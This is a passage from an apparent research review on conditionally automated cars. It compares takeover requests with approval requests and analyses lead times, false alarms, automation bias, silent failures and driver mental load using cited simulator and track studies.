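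### Matching the time available

Differences in lead time are the most serious problem when comparing takeover times and approval times from separate studies. Many takeover experiments give drivers 4 to 7 seconds before a collision or system limit, while many approval experiments let the car wait for the driver's answer. A shorter lead time changes both how quickly drivers respond and their workload, even if the alarm stays the same.

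Gruden and colleagues cite an experiment by Sanghavi and colleagues in which drivers reacted fastest with a lead time of 3 seconds, but 7 seconds was safest and least demanding. In *Psychophysiological responses to takeover requests in conditionally automated driving* (2020), drivers given 4 seconds blinked less and had stronger skin-conductance responses than drivers given 7, which the researchers interpret as greater arousal and stress. If taking over with a lead time of 4 seconds is faster but more stressful than approving without a deadline, the deadline alone might explain the difference.

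The same problem would arise in reverse if a car demanded approval too quickly. *Actual Achieved Gain and Optimal Perceived Gain* (2025), a study of how drivers decide whether to follow an automated car's suggestions, treats decision times of 0.5 and 1.5 seconds as insufficient. It also describes a tendency to follow suggestions blindly when overtaking and choosing routes. Approvals given that quickly could produce good reaction times but show little about the driver's judgement.

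The three direct comparisons avoid most of this problem because neither response had to be completed before the car reached a hazard, so they can't show which response would be better when time is short. Testing that would require giving both alarms the same short lead time, and the car's own delay would then matter.

Suppose an obstacle is 7 seconds ahead at 100 km/h when the alarm sounds. If a lane change takes 1.9 seconds, as in the earlier calculation, the car has to start steering within 5.1 seconds. In the invented example from the first section, the driver takes 4 seconds to judge the road. A driver who takes over starts steering 4.5 seconds after the alarm. A driver who approves presses the button at 4.3 seconds, and the car starts steering at 5. Both get past the obstacle, but the driver who takes over has 0.6 seconds to spare and the one who approves has 0.1.

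If each driver takes 0.3 seconds longer to decide, the takeover still succeeds but the approval comes too late, even though the approving driver presses the button before the other driver starts to steer. To stop in time at 6 m/s², the car would have to start braking by 4.7 seconds. The approval would also succeed if the manoeuvre began 0.2 seconds after the button press instead of 0.7.

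## False alarms, wrong proposals and wrong answers

When a car asks its driver to approve a proposal, the proposal may be right or wrong, and the driver may approve or refuse it. Approving a wrong proposal makes the car do something unsafe, while refusing a right one stops it from doing something useful. Whether asking helps depends on how often the car is wrong, how well drivers can tell when it is, and how much harm each kind of error does.

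### When asking the driver adds errors

Let p be the share of the car's proposals that are wrong, a the share of wrong proposals that drivers approve, and r the share of right proposals that they refuse. The total error rate is then:

pa + (1 − p)r

If the car carried out every proposal without asking, the error rate would simply be p.

Take some invented numbers. The car is wrong 5% of the time (p = 0.05), and drivers approve 60% of its wrong proposals (a = 0.6) and refuse 4% of its right ones (r = 0.04). Out of 1,000 proposals:

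| | Driver approves | Driver refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 950 right proposals | 912 | 38 (error) |
| 50 wrong proposals | 30 (error) | 20 |

The error rate is 0.068 with the driver's check and 0.05 without it. In 1,000 proposals, drivers catch 20 of the car's 50 mistakes but add 38 of their own by refusing right proposals. The check reduces errors only if drivers refuse less than p(1 − a)/(1 − p) of the right proposals, where p is the share of proposals that are wrong and a is the share of wrong proposals that drivers accept. Here that limit is 2.1%. It falls as the car improves, and would be 0.4% if only 1% of proposals were wrong.

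In the first Ulm experiment, a third of the proposals were unlawful. Drivers approved 15% of the unlawful proposals (a) and rejected 7% of the lawful ones (r), so their answers cut the error rate from 33% to just under 10%. If only 5% of the proposals had been unlawful and drivers had approved and rejected at the same rates, asking them would have raised the error rate from 5% to 7.4%.

Whether the car should ask also depends on how much harm each kind of error does. In the invented example, asking prevents 20 wrong manoeuvres and causes 38 needless refusals, so it is worthwhile if a wrong manoeuvre does more than 1.9 times as much harm as a needless refusal. Behind the delivery van, a wrong manoeuvre could cause a head-on collision and a needless refusal causes a short wait, so the car should ask. If the car is only choosing between two routes, either error wastes a few minutes, so asking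 does more harm than good.

*Actual Achieved Gain and Optimal Perceived Gain* includes a questionnaire that gives a rough idea of how drivers weigh these errors. On a scale from −10 to 10, 315 people rated the outcomes of decisions at a junction where another vehicle might be coming. Failing to avoid a vehicle that was there scored −3.96 on average, compared with 5.57 for avoiding it. Avoiding a vehicle that wasn't there scored 0.25, compared with 2.77 for driving on. The dangerous error lowered the average rating by 9.5 points and the needless avoidance by 2.5, a ratio of 3.8. At that ratio, asking for approval would be worthwhile in the invented example even though it adds errors. The true ratio for a serious crash is probably much higher, since a scale that stops at −10 leaves little room to express it.

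A needless refusal can create extra work for the driver. In the 2016 Ulm design, a refusal triggered a takeover request, so the driver then had to start driving. Requests for approval are also interruptions, and in the invented example the car interrupts its drivers 50 times for each mistake they catch.

### Agreeing without checking

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's suggestion instead of judging the situation oneself. It increases a, the share of wrong proposals that the driver approves, but it also reduces r, the share of right proposals that the driver refuses. If the driver approves everything, a is 1 and r is 0, so the error rate is p, the share of proposals that are wrong. This is the same error rate as if the car acted without asking for approval.

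*Actual Achieved Gain and Optimal Perceived Gain* reports two experiments, with 54 people each, on how readily people follow a car's suggestions. Participants watched a simulated car drive on a monitor. A voice stated the system's accuracy, described the situation and suggested what to do, such as overtaking or staying behind. Participants chose by pressing a key. With no time limit, they took 3.5 seconds on average, and they followed the suggestions more often when the stated accuracy was higher.

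In the second experiment, the voice always stated an accuracy of 90%, and participants had 0.5, 1.5 or 2.5 seconds to decide. When the decision was whether to avoid a collision, the shortest limit made them follow the suggestion more often, and one participant reported having "no time to think but to press what I hear". When the decision was about overtaking or choosing a route, time pressure made people more cautious, whatever the car suggested. A driver under time pressure may therefore agree with the car or act cautiously, depending on the type of decision. Caution makes drivers less likely to approve an overtaking manoeuvre wrongly, but more likely to refuse one needlessly.

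The researchers decided in advance which suggestions were right and never told the participants which ones they were. The experiments therefore show more about how readily people follow suggestions than about how well they check them, and they can't provide a realistic value of *a* for a driver who can see the road.

The same researchers tried to improve decisions by sounding three beeps before some suggestions. This selective alert sounded only when time was short and the task was one in which earlier participants had tended to decide badly. Eight people tried the selective alert, an alert before every suggestion and no alert, making 12 decisions with each. They were right 38.4% more often with the selective alert than with none, but only 4.3% more often than with the alert before every suggestion. So almost all of the improvement could have come from hearing beeps, and little from choosing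 when to sound them. The computer also chose the situations, time limits and system accuracy at random, and with so few decisions, one condition may have been easier by chance.

The researchers suggest that a car could decide for itself when it predicts that the driver will comply. This would spare drivers some pointless questions. But predicting that the driver will agree doesn't show that the proposal is right, and drivers who always agree may be the least likely to have checked it.

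### Taking over from a car that is right

Drivers can also reject a correct action that the car takes without asking, by braking or steering while it is avoiding a hazard. This can be more dangerous than refusing a proposal, because the manoeuvre is already under way.

*Do you trust me?* (2023) tested this on a track with 36 drivers aged 30 to 75. It used the Wizard-of-Oz method, in which a person secretly or discreetly does the work of a machine. An experimenter in the back seat drove with a second set of controls. The drivers knew that this person could take control if necessary, but the researchers presented the car as automated. After about two hours on public roads, the car followed another vehicle round the track at 45 mph (72 km/h) in simulated Level 3 automation. About 78 metres before a cardboard box, one vehicle braked and the other swerved, which revealed the box. The drivers didn't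 need to do anything.

Only two drivers intervened, one while the car was braking and one while it was swerving. Eleven reached for the wheel or the brake pedal. Most of the drivers, including both who intervened, were looking at the road just before the manoeuvre, so inattention alone does not explain why the others did not intervene.

Both interventions were safe. The driver whose car was braking steered round the box. The other driver pressed the brake while the car swerved but didn't steer until it had finished changing lanes. If braking had immediately switched off the automated steering, nobody would have been steering for part of that lane change. Letting drivers brake without switching off the automation, as Illgner and colleagues did, would remove this danger.

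Simulator studies cited in *Do you trust me?* found many more interventions. In one by Becker and colleagues, drivers intervened in 15.7 to 25.5% of critical braking manoeuvres, and some of these interventions led to collisions. In another, by Karakaya and Bengler, more than half of drivers intervened when the car was bringing itself to a safe state. The manoeuvres on the track were gentler, at about 0.3 g (3 m/s²), and some drivers may have felt reassured by the experimenter behind them. With only two interventions among 36 drivers, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to nearly 20%, so the track result doesn't show that wrongful interventions are rare.

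### Why most alarms for a rare hazard can be false

A false alarm is one that sounds when there is no hazard. Even an accurate system can produce more false alarms than true ones if hazards are rare.

Let b be the share of situations that are hazardous, h the share of hazardous situations in which the alarm sounds, and f the share of harmless ones in which it also sounds. By Bayes' rule, the share of alarms that are true is:

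bh / (bh + (1 − b)f)

Suppose a car assesses 100,000 situations, of which 100 are hazardous. Its alarm sounds in 99% of the hazardous situations and in 1% of the harmless ones. This gives 99 true alarms and 999 false ones, so only 9% of the alarms are true. Detecting every hazard would barely raise this share, because it would add one true alarm. For half the alarms to be true, the alarm would have to sound in only about 0.1% of harmless situations. Designers can achieve this by requiring stronger evidence before the alarm sounds, but the car will then miss more hazards or warn of them later.

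The same arithmetic applies to drivers' refusals. In the invented example above, only 20 of the 58 refused proposals were wrong. A car that learned from these refusals would mostly learn to avoid things it had been right to propose.

False-alarm rates vary widely among warning systems. Lees and Lee (2007), in *The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response*, cite a road test of collision warnings in which 66 drivers covered 49,000 miles with the system on. The system gave about one warning and 0.45 false alarms per 100 miles. They also cite a computer analysis of four warning algorithms in which the false-alarm rate ranged from 14.5 to 74.6%, depending on the algorithm and the situation. These systems warned people who were driving, so the figures don't show how often takeover requests are false.

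### When people ignore alarms

People who hear many false alarms may start to ignore the true ones, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) reports four laboratory experiments on this effect with 256 people. Participants ran a simulated chemical plant in which an alarm marked containers that seemed faulty. They had 5 seconds to send each container for rework or let it pass, and also had to do mental arithmetic for another task.

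In every condition, the alarm sounded for 80% of the faulty containers and 40% of the good ones. The researchers varied only the share of containers that were faulty, so that between 10% and 90% of alarms were true. By Bayes' rule, 10% of alarms are true when about 5% of containers are faulty, and 90% when about 82% are. The same alarm can therefore seem useless or reliable depending on how common faults are.

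| Experiment | Participants | Could they check an alarm? | What they did when 10% of alarms were true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56 | No | Responded to about 16% of alarms by the second half |
| 2 | 80 | Yes, in about 8 s | Checked almost every alarm |
| 3 | 60 | Yes, in about 14 s | Still checked more often than they ignored or obeyed |
| 4 | 60 | Yes, but with a third task to do | Ignored most alarms |

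Ignoring alarms in the first experiment was partly rational. Ignoring every alarm gives the most correct decisions if most alarms are false, people can't tell which are true, and responding to a false alarm is as bad as ignoring a true one. Of the 35 people whose alarms were true at most half the time, 16 ignored more than 90% of them. Another 16 responded to some and ignored others, although they could not tell which were true.

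Being able to check the alarms changed this in the second experiment. Nobody in the two groups with the fewest true alarms ignored nearly all the alarms. People made correct decisions 98% of the time when 10% of alarms were true, but only 87% of the time when 90% were. When the alarms were usually right, many people obeyed them without checking. However, checking took time from the arithmetic task. When half or fewer of the alarms were true, people completed about 61 orders on average, compared with 75 in the first experiment.

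A driver can usually check an alarm by looking at the road, which takes less time than using the menus in the laboratory. This supports giving drivers a clear view and a stated reason for the alarm. But a takeover request 5 to 7 seconds ahead leaves little time for checking, and the driver can't see some of the reasons for it, such as a sensor fault. A driver absorbed in work is also more like the people in the fourth experiment, who ignored most alarms when few were true.

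Manzey and colleagues recommend clearly instructing people to respond to every alarm when they can't check the alarms and missing a real one would be serious. Pilots follow such a rule for instructions from their collision-avoidance system. Takeover requests at Level 3 need the same rule, since the car may be unable to continue. The rule is easier to follow if false requests are rare.

### Unnecessary, random and badly timed alarms

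Drivers may tolerate an unnecessary alarm if they can see what caused it. Lees and Lee tested this in a simulator with 64 people driving manually. Each drove for about 27 minutes and met 17 events, such as a vehicle straying into their lane, but only five required action. One group had no warning system, and another got warnings only for those five events. Drivers in the other two groups got 17 warnings, 12 of them unnecessary. One group got the unnecessary warnings with the harmless events, while the other got them 100 metres before or after, which made them seem random.

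Although only 29% of the warnings were right in both groups, the drivers responded very differently:

| | Needless warnings with a visible cause | Needless warnings that seemed random |
|---|---|---|
| Braked after a needless warning | 82% | 35% |
| Average reduction in speed | 3.35 m/s | 0.23 m/s |
| Average trust, from 1 to 5 | 3.8 | 2.5 |

Drivers who got only accurate warnings rated their trust at 3.3. Four of the five critical events developed slowly enough for drivers to watch. In those four, drivers who had heard random warnings slowed down less and swerved more often than drivers who had heard accurate warnings or needless warnings with a visible cause. Drivers whose needless warnings had a visible cause braked most often.

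These benefits may not last. A needless warning about every two minutes would probably annoy a car owner within a week, and slowing by 12 km/h unnecessarily can surprise whoever is behind. The type of warning also made no significant difference in the fifth critical event, when a parked car suddenly pulled out. Still, the results give designers a reason to remove inexplicable alarms before overcautious ones, and to display the cause of any alarm that remains.

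An alarm can also correctly signal a hazard but sound at the wrong time. Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Examining driving behaviors and trust in an in-vehicle warning system under uncertainty*, gave 36 drivers warnings at a simulated roundabout. The timing errors were small for half the drivers and large for the other half. Trust was higher in the group with small errors and rose over time, while it fell in the group with large errors. Large errors also made driving less safe. A very early warning may look false to a driver who can't see the hazard yet, and a late one leaves less time to act, so counting only true and false alarms would miss both problems.

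### Failures without an alarm

The car may also fail to recognise a hazard and drive on without sounding an alarm. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Awareness to Intent*, call this a silent failure. They put 48 drivers in a simulated Level 2 car that failed silently six times on a city drive. In three cases the hazard was in plain view, such as a pedestrian crossing against a red light. In the other three it was hidden at first, for example behind a parked car.

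Drivers took over in 85.5% of the failures. The simulator paused as soon as they turned the wheel by more than 10 degrees or pressed the brake beyond 10%, and skipped the rest of the event, so it is unknown whether they would have avoided the hazard. The takeover buffer averaged 1.1 seconds. By the earlier calculation, a driver at 50 km/h needs at least 1.2 seconds to stop, so some of these takeovers could have ended in a crash. The drivers had also practised with a silent failure beforehand, so an owner who has never experienced one would probably do worse.

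Takeovers were less successful at night and when the hazard was hidden at first. The buffer was 0.6 seconds shorter at night than by day, and about a second shorter for hidden hazards than for visible ones. Wang and colleagues write in their discussion that drivers had better situation awareness at night, but it was lower in their results.

Without an alarm, drivers can still notice a failure if the car displays the objects it has detected or its planned path. In one study, one group of drivers saw coloured boxes around the objects the car had recognised, one saw its planned path, one saw both and one saw neither. When the car failed, a box was missing or the planned path ran through the hazard. The boxes alone improved drivers' ratings of their situation awareness compared with no display. The two displays with a planned path significantly increased trust, but it is doubtful that more trust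 is a benefit when the car fails repeatedly.

None of the displays had a significant direct effect on whether drivers took over. A statistical model suggested that the displays helped indirectly by improving situation awareness, which was associated with more successful takeovers. However, drivers rated their awareness after each event, when they already knew whether they had reacted in time. It is therefore too early to rely on such displays to make up for missing alarms.

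The experiments at the simulated plant suggest why people may not notice a silent failure. In the second experiment, when 98% of the containers that the alarm had passed were good, people checked almost none of them. When 93% were good, they checked about 40%, but only about 9% if they had a third task to do. A driver whose car fails silently once in thousands of kilometres has far less reason to check, and a Level 3 driver is allowed not to watch at all.

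### What each error does under the two designs

| Error | Direct-response alarm | Indirect-response alarm |
|---|---|---|
| False alarm | The driver takes over from a car that could have continued | The driver answers a needless question while the car keeps driving |
| Ignored alarm | The automation may reach its limit with nobody ready to drive | The car waits under a consent rule and acts under a veto rule |
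| Wrong advice or proposal | The driver may follow it, but can notice the mistake while steering | The car carries it out if the driver approves and doesn't cancel in time |
| Right action rejected | The driver interrupts a manoeuvre that was working | The car waits or hands over control |
| Late alarm | The driver has less time to take over | The driver has less time to judge the proposal |
| No alarm | Only a driver who is watching can respond | Only a driver who is watching can respond |

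A false alarm does more harm when it hands over control than when it asks for approval. After a handover, the driver has to start driving and may choose the wrong manoeuvre when none was needed. With a needless request for approval, the driver only has to look at the road and press a button.

A wrong proposal is more dangerous with an approve button, because one careless tap can make the car carry out the whole manoeuvre. A driver who follows a wrong arrow by hand still has to steer into the next lane and, judging by the mirror checks in the traffic jam study, is more likely to check that lane first.

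A right proposal can also become wrong while the driver is deciding. Suppose a car following a vehicle at 70 km/h proposes overtaking when an oncoming car is 600 metres away and travelling at 100 km/h. Overtaking needs about 400 metres of clear road, as calculated earlier, so the proposal is right. In the study by Pichen and colleagues, drivers took an average of 6.9 seconds to approve with the steering wheel and indicator. After that delay, the oncoming car would be only about 274 metres away. The car should therefore check again after the driver answers, and withdraw the proposal if its sensors can't confirm that the road is still clear.

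A false alarm does less harm when the car only asks for approval, so designers may be tempted to let it ask at the slightest doubt. If nearly all of its proposals are right, drivers will have little reason to keep checking them. In the invented example, if a rose from 0.6 to 0.9, drivers would catch only 5 of the car's 50 mistakes instead of 20, and the car would still interrupt them 1,000 times.

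## The mental load of driving, monitoring and answering

Every alarm interrupts the driver, whether or not the car needed help. How hard it is to answer depends on the driver's mental load before the alarm sounds, how sharply that load then rises, and how long it takes to fall again. A single rating of mental load for the whole drive combines all three.

In an invented example, a driver's load is 30 out of 100 throughout a 20-minute automated drive, except for the 15 seconds after a takeover request, when it rises to 90. The average for the drive is 30.8. If the car asks for approval instead and the load rises only to 60, the average is 30.4. The two alarms differ by 30 points while the driver is answering, but by less than half a point in the average. By that average, manual driving at a steady 50 would look much harder than either.

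A low mental load before the alarm may make it harder for the driver to answer. A driver who has stopped following the traffic has more to catch up on, and a bored or drowsy driver may respond more weakly.

### Before the alarm

On the test track, Figalová and colleagues had 30 people spend about 17 minutes each in manual, Level 2 and Level 3 driving. The car drove itself in the same way at both automated levels, but drivers had to supervise it only at Level 2, where it failed once by drifting slowly to the right. At Level 3, it never issued a takeover request. Nobody had a non-driving task.

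On the NASA-TLX questionnaire, drivers rated Level 3, but not Level 2, as less demanding than manual driving. Their average ratings of mental demand were 6.8 for manual driving, 7.4 for Level 2 and 3.8 for Level 3. They rated physical demand at 4.9 for Level 2 and 2.2 for Level 3, although the car steered in both. Being responsible for the car seems to be demanding in itself. The drift may also have raised the Level 2 ratings, even among the six drivers who didn't notice it, because the safety driver had to steer the car back for them.

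Tesla owners interviewed for *(Mis-)use of standard Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta* described a similar difference. They found motorway driving easier with Autopilot on, but the test version of Full Self-Driving increased their load because they had to watch it constantly for mistakes. Level 3 does not always feel easier than manual driving, though. Figalová and colleagues cite a German motorway study by Várhelyi and colleagues in which drivers rated the load of the two about the same.

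#### The brain's response to stray sounds

Figalová and colleagues also measured how much attention drivers gave to sounds unrelated to driving. Drivers wore headphones and an electrode cap. They heard a long series of beeps with an occasional unexpected sound, such as laughter or a helicopter, and the researchers told them they could ignore all of it.

An unexpected sound briefly draws attention even when a person has no reason to listen. About a third of a second after the sound, electrodes on the scalp pick up a small peak in electrical activity, called the P3a, towards the front of the head. A higher peak indicates that the sound drew more attention.

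Researchers usually assume that a demanding task leaves less attention for stray sounds, so that the P3a shrinks as mental load rises. Figalová and colleagues therefore expected a higher peak at Level 3 than in manual driving, but it averaged 1.44 microvolts in manual driving, 1.05 at Level 2 and 0.92 at Level 3. If the P3a measured only load, these results would mean that Level 3 was more demanding than manual driving, which contradicts the drivers' own ratings.

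The researchers suggest another explanation, that drivers stay alert to their surroundings because a horn or a siren may matter to them, and pay less attention to the outside once the car takes over. None of these drivers had tried automated driving before, so its novelty may also have absorbed them. Earlier simulator studies found lower P3a peaks in manual than in automated driving, so the P3a can't yet serve as a simple measure of load.

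Drivers paid less attention to outside sounds at Level 3 than in manual driving, which still gives designers a reason to make Level 3 alarms conspicuous. This is an inference, because the drivers had no reason to listen to these sounds and might notice a familiar takeover tone more easily.

#### Sleepiness after 17 minutes

Drivers also became sleepier at Level 3. In *Fatigue and mental underload further pronounced in L3 conditionally automated driving* (Figalová, Bieg and colleagues, 2023), 23 drivers rated themselves 0.8 points sleepier on a nine-point scale after Level 3 than after manual driving. Their alpha waves, which tend to strengthen with drowsiness, were stronger at Level 3, and their theta waves, which tend to strengthen with mental effort, were weaker. The data apparently come from the same experiment as the earlier paper's, so the two papers are not independent evidence.

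These differences were small, but they appeared after only 17 minutes. In the traffic jam study described earlier, four drivers fell asleep. A book or a phone might keep a Level 3 driver more alert, but it would use the driver's spare mental capacity for something other than the road.

### When the alarm sounds

*Psychophysiological responses to takeover requests in conditionally automated driving* shows how the jump in load develops second by second. In a simulator, 102 students did a memory task on a tablet for about 90 seconds at a time, until the car gave them 4 or 7 seconds' notice to take over. Skin conductance increases when a person sweats slightly, as people do when startled or tense.

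The signals changed at very different times:

| Signal | Difference between conditions | Time after the request |
|---|---|---|
| Blinking | Less with a 4 s lead time than with 7 s | 2 to 4 s |
| Skin conductance | Higher with a 4 s lead time than with 7 s | 5 to 9 s |
| Heart rate | Rose more often in heavy traffic than in light traffic | 12 to 27 s |

Drivers reacted after 2.3 seconds on average, so most had already responded when their skin conductance peaked at about 5 seconds. A researcher who looked only at the first 3 seconds would see only some of the change in blinking.

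The signals also responded to different conditions. Heart rate rose by at least 2 beats per minute in 48% of takeovers in heavy traffic and 38% in light traffic, but lead time did not affect it significantly. The researchers interpret the skin response as stress, partly because it was stronger when drivers' faces looked more negative. That correlation was weak (−0.16 at its strongest), so it is safer to conclude only that the shorter lead time increased arousal.

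Pupils also widen with mental effort. *Pupillary dynamics during hands-off L2 driving and transitions of control* (Goodridge, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026) reports pupil measurements from 38 drivers in a simulator that kept the scene at daytime brightness, so that changes in light would not affect the results. Drivers supervised the car with their hands off the wheel for about two minutes at a time before it asked them to take over. On one of two drives, they also listened to a sequence of digits and had to repeat the digit from two places earlier. The car ahead braked sharply after some of the takeover requests, while the rest involved no hazard.

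| Average pupil diameter in the 11 s after the request | No hazard | Braking car, 5 s to collision | Braking car, 3 s to collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervising only | 3.86 mm | 3.93 mm | 3.92 mm |
| Supervising with the memory task | 4.14 mm | 4.15 mm | 4.14 mm |

The memory task widened drivers' pupils by nearly 0.3 mm, while the braking car widened them by less than 0.1 mm, and only when drivers had no memory task. Goodridge and colleagues suspect a ceiling effect, in which already wide pupils can't widen much further. Drivers may also have dropped the memory task when the alarm sounded, reducing their mental load just as the braking car added to it. Either way, a camera that measures pupil size may not show how hard a takeover is for a driver who was already busy.

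Drivers whose pupils were wide just before the request also showed a smaller increase in pupil size in the first two seconds after it. This fits half of adaptive gain theory, which predicts that both too much and too little arousal weaken the response to a single event, as in the inverted U described earlier. However, the size of the pupil response did not predict how quickly drivers reacted.

The other half of the theory, that underload makes the jump harder, matters more for a drowsy driver at Level 3, but these experiments did not test it. Drivers in the pupil study drove manually for 30 seconds before each two-minute stretch of automation, so they had little time to become drowsy. Drivers on the test track did become sleepier, but the car never issued a takeover request at Level 3. The claim is therefore a reasonable inference but not yet a measured result. To test it, researchers would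 have to leave drivers with nothing to do for much longer and then sound an alarm.

### After the takeover

The extra load continues after the driver takes control. In the pupil study, drivers switched off the automation an average of about a second after the request, but their pupils widened most several seconds later. Goodridge and colleagues think this may reflect the effort of getting back into driving more than the shock of the alarm. This fits the experiments by Gruden and colleagues, in which pupil size and skin conductance settled slowly.

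Part of this effort may go into working out why the alarm sounded. Drivers in the pupil study concentrated on the road when the car ahead braked, but looked down more when there was no hazard, presumably to check the dashboard. Stating the reason for the request could reduce this searching.

A longer lead time can also increase mental work. *Analyzing the Influencing Factors and Workload Variation of Takeover Behavior* reports larger pupils in the later stages of a takeover when drivers had more time, which the researchers attribute to drivers looking at the road for longer to make sure it was safe. With 7 seconds instead of 4, a driver may feel less stress but think harder. Designers should want drivers to make that effort, so the alarm that causes the least mental load is not necessarily the best one.

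### Warning the driver before the alarm

A car could make the jump in load more gradual by warning the driver that a takeover request is becoming more likely. Figalová, Chuang and colleagues tested this with a strip of lights around the windscreen of a simulator in *Ambient Light Conveying Reliability Improves Drivers’ Takeover Performance without Increasing Mental Workload*. The 42 drivers searched a screen for a letter Q among many Os while the car drove at Level 3. For half of them, the light changed from green to yellow, orange and then red in the 7 seconds before each takeover request. For the others, it stayed green until they took over.

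Drivers who got the colour warnings drove more smoothly after taking over, but only in the second half of the experiment, when the other group's driving became jerkier. The warnings had no significant effect on mental load, measured by either drivers' ratings or their brain waves. With 21 drivers in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest increase.

The benefit may come from the 7 seconds' notice rather than the information about the car's reliability. To separate the two, the researchers would have to give the second group a plain "get ready" signal 7 seconds before each request.

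Many colour changes were false warnings. The light turned yellow 24 times, and a takeover request followed only 10 of those changes (42%). Requests followed 63% of changes to orange and 83% of changes to red. Most drivers said they learned to ignore yellow and respond only to orange and red, which was sensible given these rates.

A light that is too intrusive can add to the driver's mental load. *Designing transparency for automated driving* reports simulator experiments with 54 people, in which drivers' mental load was substantially higher with lights that blinked or slowly faded in and out than with a constant light.

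### A questionnaire about the takeover itself

Mosaferchi, Mortezapour and colleagues (2025), in *AV-TLX for measuring (mental) workload while driving AVs*, developed a questionnaire that separates the load of taking over from the load of the rest of a Level 3 drive. The NASA-TLX ratings could apply to almost any task. AV-TLX has 19 statements about automated driving, and drivers mark how far they agree with each on a seven-point scale. Some statements cover matters that NASA-TLX doesn't mention:

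- whether the driver had enough time to take over;
- whether repeated takeover requests were a burden;
- whether the driver could concentrate on personal activities while the car drove;
- whether the car made its decisions clear.

Seven of the statements concern the takeover and 13 concern automated driving, with one counting towards both. Researchers can therefore score the two separately.

In a first test, 25 students answered both questionnaires after a 15-minute simulator session. Total scores on the two questionnaires correlated moderately (0.6). The average takeover score was 3.2 out of 7, almost the same as the average for the whole questionnaire, so the test showed no marked increase in load at the takeover. That may be because the students answered only once, after three takeovers with 30 seconds, 5 seconds and a minute of warning. To measure the load of a single takeover, researchers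 would need to ask about it immediately afterwards.

The wording can also make the answers hard to interpret. One statement is that having enough time to take over reduced the driver's mental load. A driver might disagree because there was too little time, or because the takeover was never demanding. The questionnaire has no statements about approving a manoeuvre, so researchers who wanted to use it for approval alarms would have to add some, such as one about whether the car's proposal was easy to check.

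### What approving a manoeuvre might change

None of these studies recorded drivers' pupils, skin conductance or brain activity while they approved a manoeuvre. The only measurements of the mental load of approving are the ratings in the direct comparisons. Approving was rated moderately less demanding than driving in one study, and the ratings did not differ significantly in another. Anything else about the load of approving has to be inferred from takeovers.

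A driver who approves a manoeuvre does not have to control the car, so the mental load should fall sooner than after a takeover. How much sooner depends on what the driver does next. A driver who can still cancel the manoeuvre should watch until it is complete, and the ratings from the test track suggest that supervising a car can be as demanding as driving it.

The driver still has to assess the scene, which may be the harder part. *Highly automated driving*, a study of the abilities that help drivers avoid a collision when they take over, found that working memory mattered most, followed by hand-eye coordination. A driver who approves an overtaking manoeuvre needs less hand-eye coordination, but still has to remember what was in the mirror while checking the road ahead.

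Being busy with another task might affect approvals more than takeovers. Goodridge and colleagues cite several studies in which drivers under high mental load braked or steered away from an obstacle as quickly as usual. The sight of something rapidly getting closer may trigger this reaction almost automatically. Changing lanes requires deliberate looks at the mirrors and the next lane. In an experiment by Choi and colleagues, drivers under load took longer to cross into the next lane after they had started to steer. Approving a lane change depends on the same looks, often with no approaching obstacle to prompt a reaction. A preoccupied driver might therefore press the button promptly after a poor check, and the reaction time would not reveal the problem.

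Frequent approval requests could also cancel out the reduction in mental load. In the invented example of the 20-minute drive, ten approval requests would raise the average load to about 34, compared with about 31 for the single takeover request, even though each approval is much easier than a takeover.

The timing of requests matters as well as their number. *Psychophysiological responses to takeover requests in conditionally automated driving* cites an experiment by Wintersberger and colleagues in which drivers had stronger skin-conductance responses when a takeover request interrupted a task than when it came between two tasks. A takeover request usually can't wait for a convenient moment, but a request for approval often can. Behind the delivery van, the car could let the driver finish typing a message before asking whether to overtake. It would need to detect what the driver was doing,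 which is easier if the driver is using the car's own screen.

Occasional approval requests might also help an underloaded driver by giving them a reason to look at the road. Researchers could test this by having two groups ride for an hour, one with an approval request every ten minutes and one with none. Both groups would then get the same takeover request. If the approval requests help, the first group should be less sleepy before the takeover request and choose the right manoeuvre more often after it.

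## What happens when the driver has too little time or does not answer

Drivers sometimes answer an alarm late or not at all, so both designs need a fallback, a safe action the car takes by itself. A car that has asked the driver to take over must keep driving until the driver has control, or bring itself to a safe stop. A car that has asked for approval needs a fallback that doesn't depend on the answer.

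Behind the delivery van, that action is to wait. Elsewhere it is harder to find. Suppose a car on a motorway proposes to move left because its lane ends in 300 metres. If the driver doesn't answer, the car has to stop before the lane runs out, with traffic coming up behind. The car should therefore ask while it still has room to stop gently.

Stopping also has risks. A stationary car in a motorway lane is the kind of obstacle that makes other automated cars sound an alarm, so a good fallback includes finding a better place to stop if there is one.

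### Warnings half a second before the car leaves its lane

Some Level 2 cars switch off their automation with almost no notice. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes a crash in October 2022 in which a car took a curved motorway exit at 111 km/h without slowing down. Its automated steering switched off 2.4 seconds before it hit the guardrail, and the rest of the automation switched off 0.65 seconds later. The car gave no warning, and the driver braked and steered only 0.75 seconds before the impact.

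The researchers then tested two Level 2 cars from different manufacturers on a closed track. In a bend with a radius of 250 metres, both cars stayed in their lane at 60 km/h and both left it at 120 km/h. Neither car issued a takeover request, so Li and colleagues counted the lane-departure warning as one. One car gave this warning an average of 0.56 seconds before leaving its lane, and the other 0.47 seconds before. At 120 km/h, a car travels about 16 metres in 0.47 seconds.

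No driver can rely on a warning that late. Even the fastest group in the meta-analysis of takeover times took 0.69 seconds on average. Lane keeping also switched off as soon as the warning sounded, so the driver had no help staying in the lane while reacting. A Level 2 driver should already be watching the road and may notice the drift sooner, but a Level 3 driver reading a book could not respond in time.

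At 60 km/h, neither car recognised an overturned vehicle, a traffic cone or a cardboard box, so the driver got no warning.

Li and colleagues conclude that drivers need at least 1.87 seconds to take over by steering and 4.12 seconds to take over by braking. These figures are unsuitable as minimum lead times because neither is a measured reaction time. Both include 1.40 seconds, the average time left before a collision when the test drivers took control from a car that had missed an obstacle. The test rules had the drivers wait until a collision was no more than 2 seconds away, so the 1.40-second average largely reflects the rules.

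### Asking the driver to look before asking for a takeover

Lead times are often short because a car has to detect a hazard before it can warn the driver. A map can show that a zebra crossing lies ahead long before the car's sensors can detect whether anyone is about to step onto it. *Beyond mere take-over requests* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) uses this earlier notice to split the alarm into two stages.

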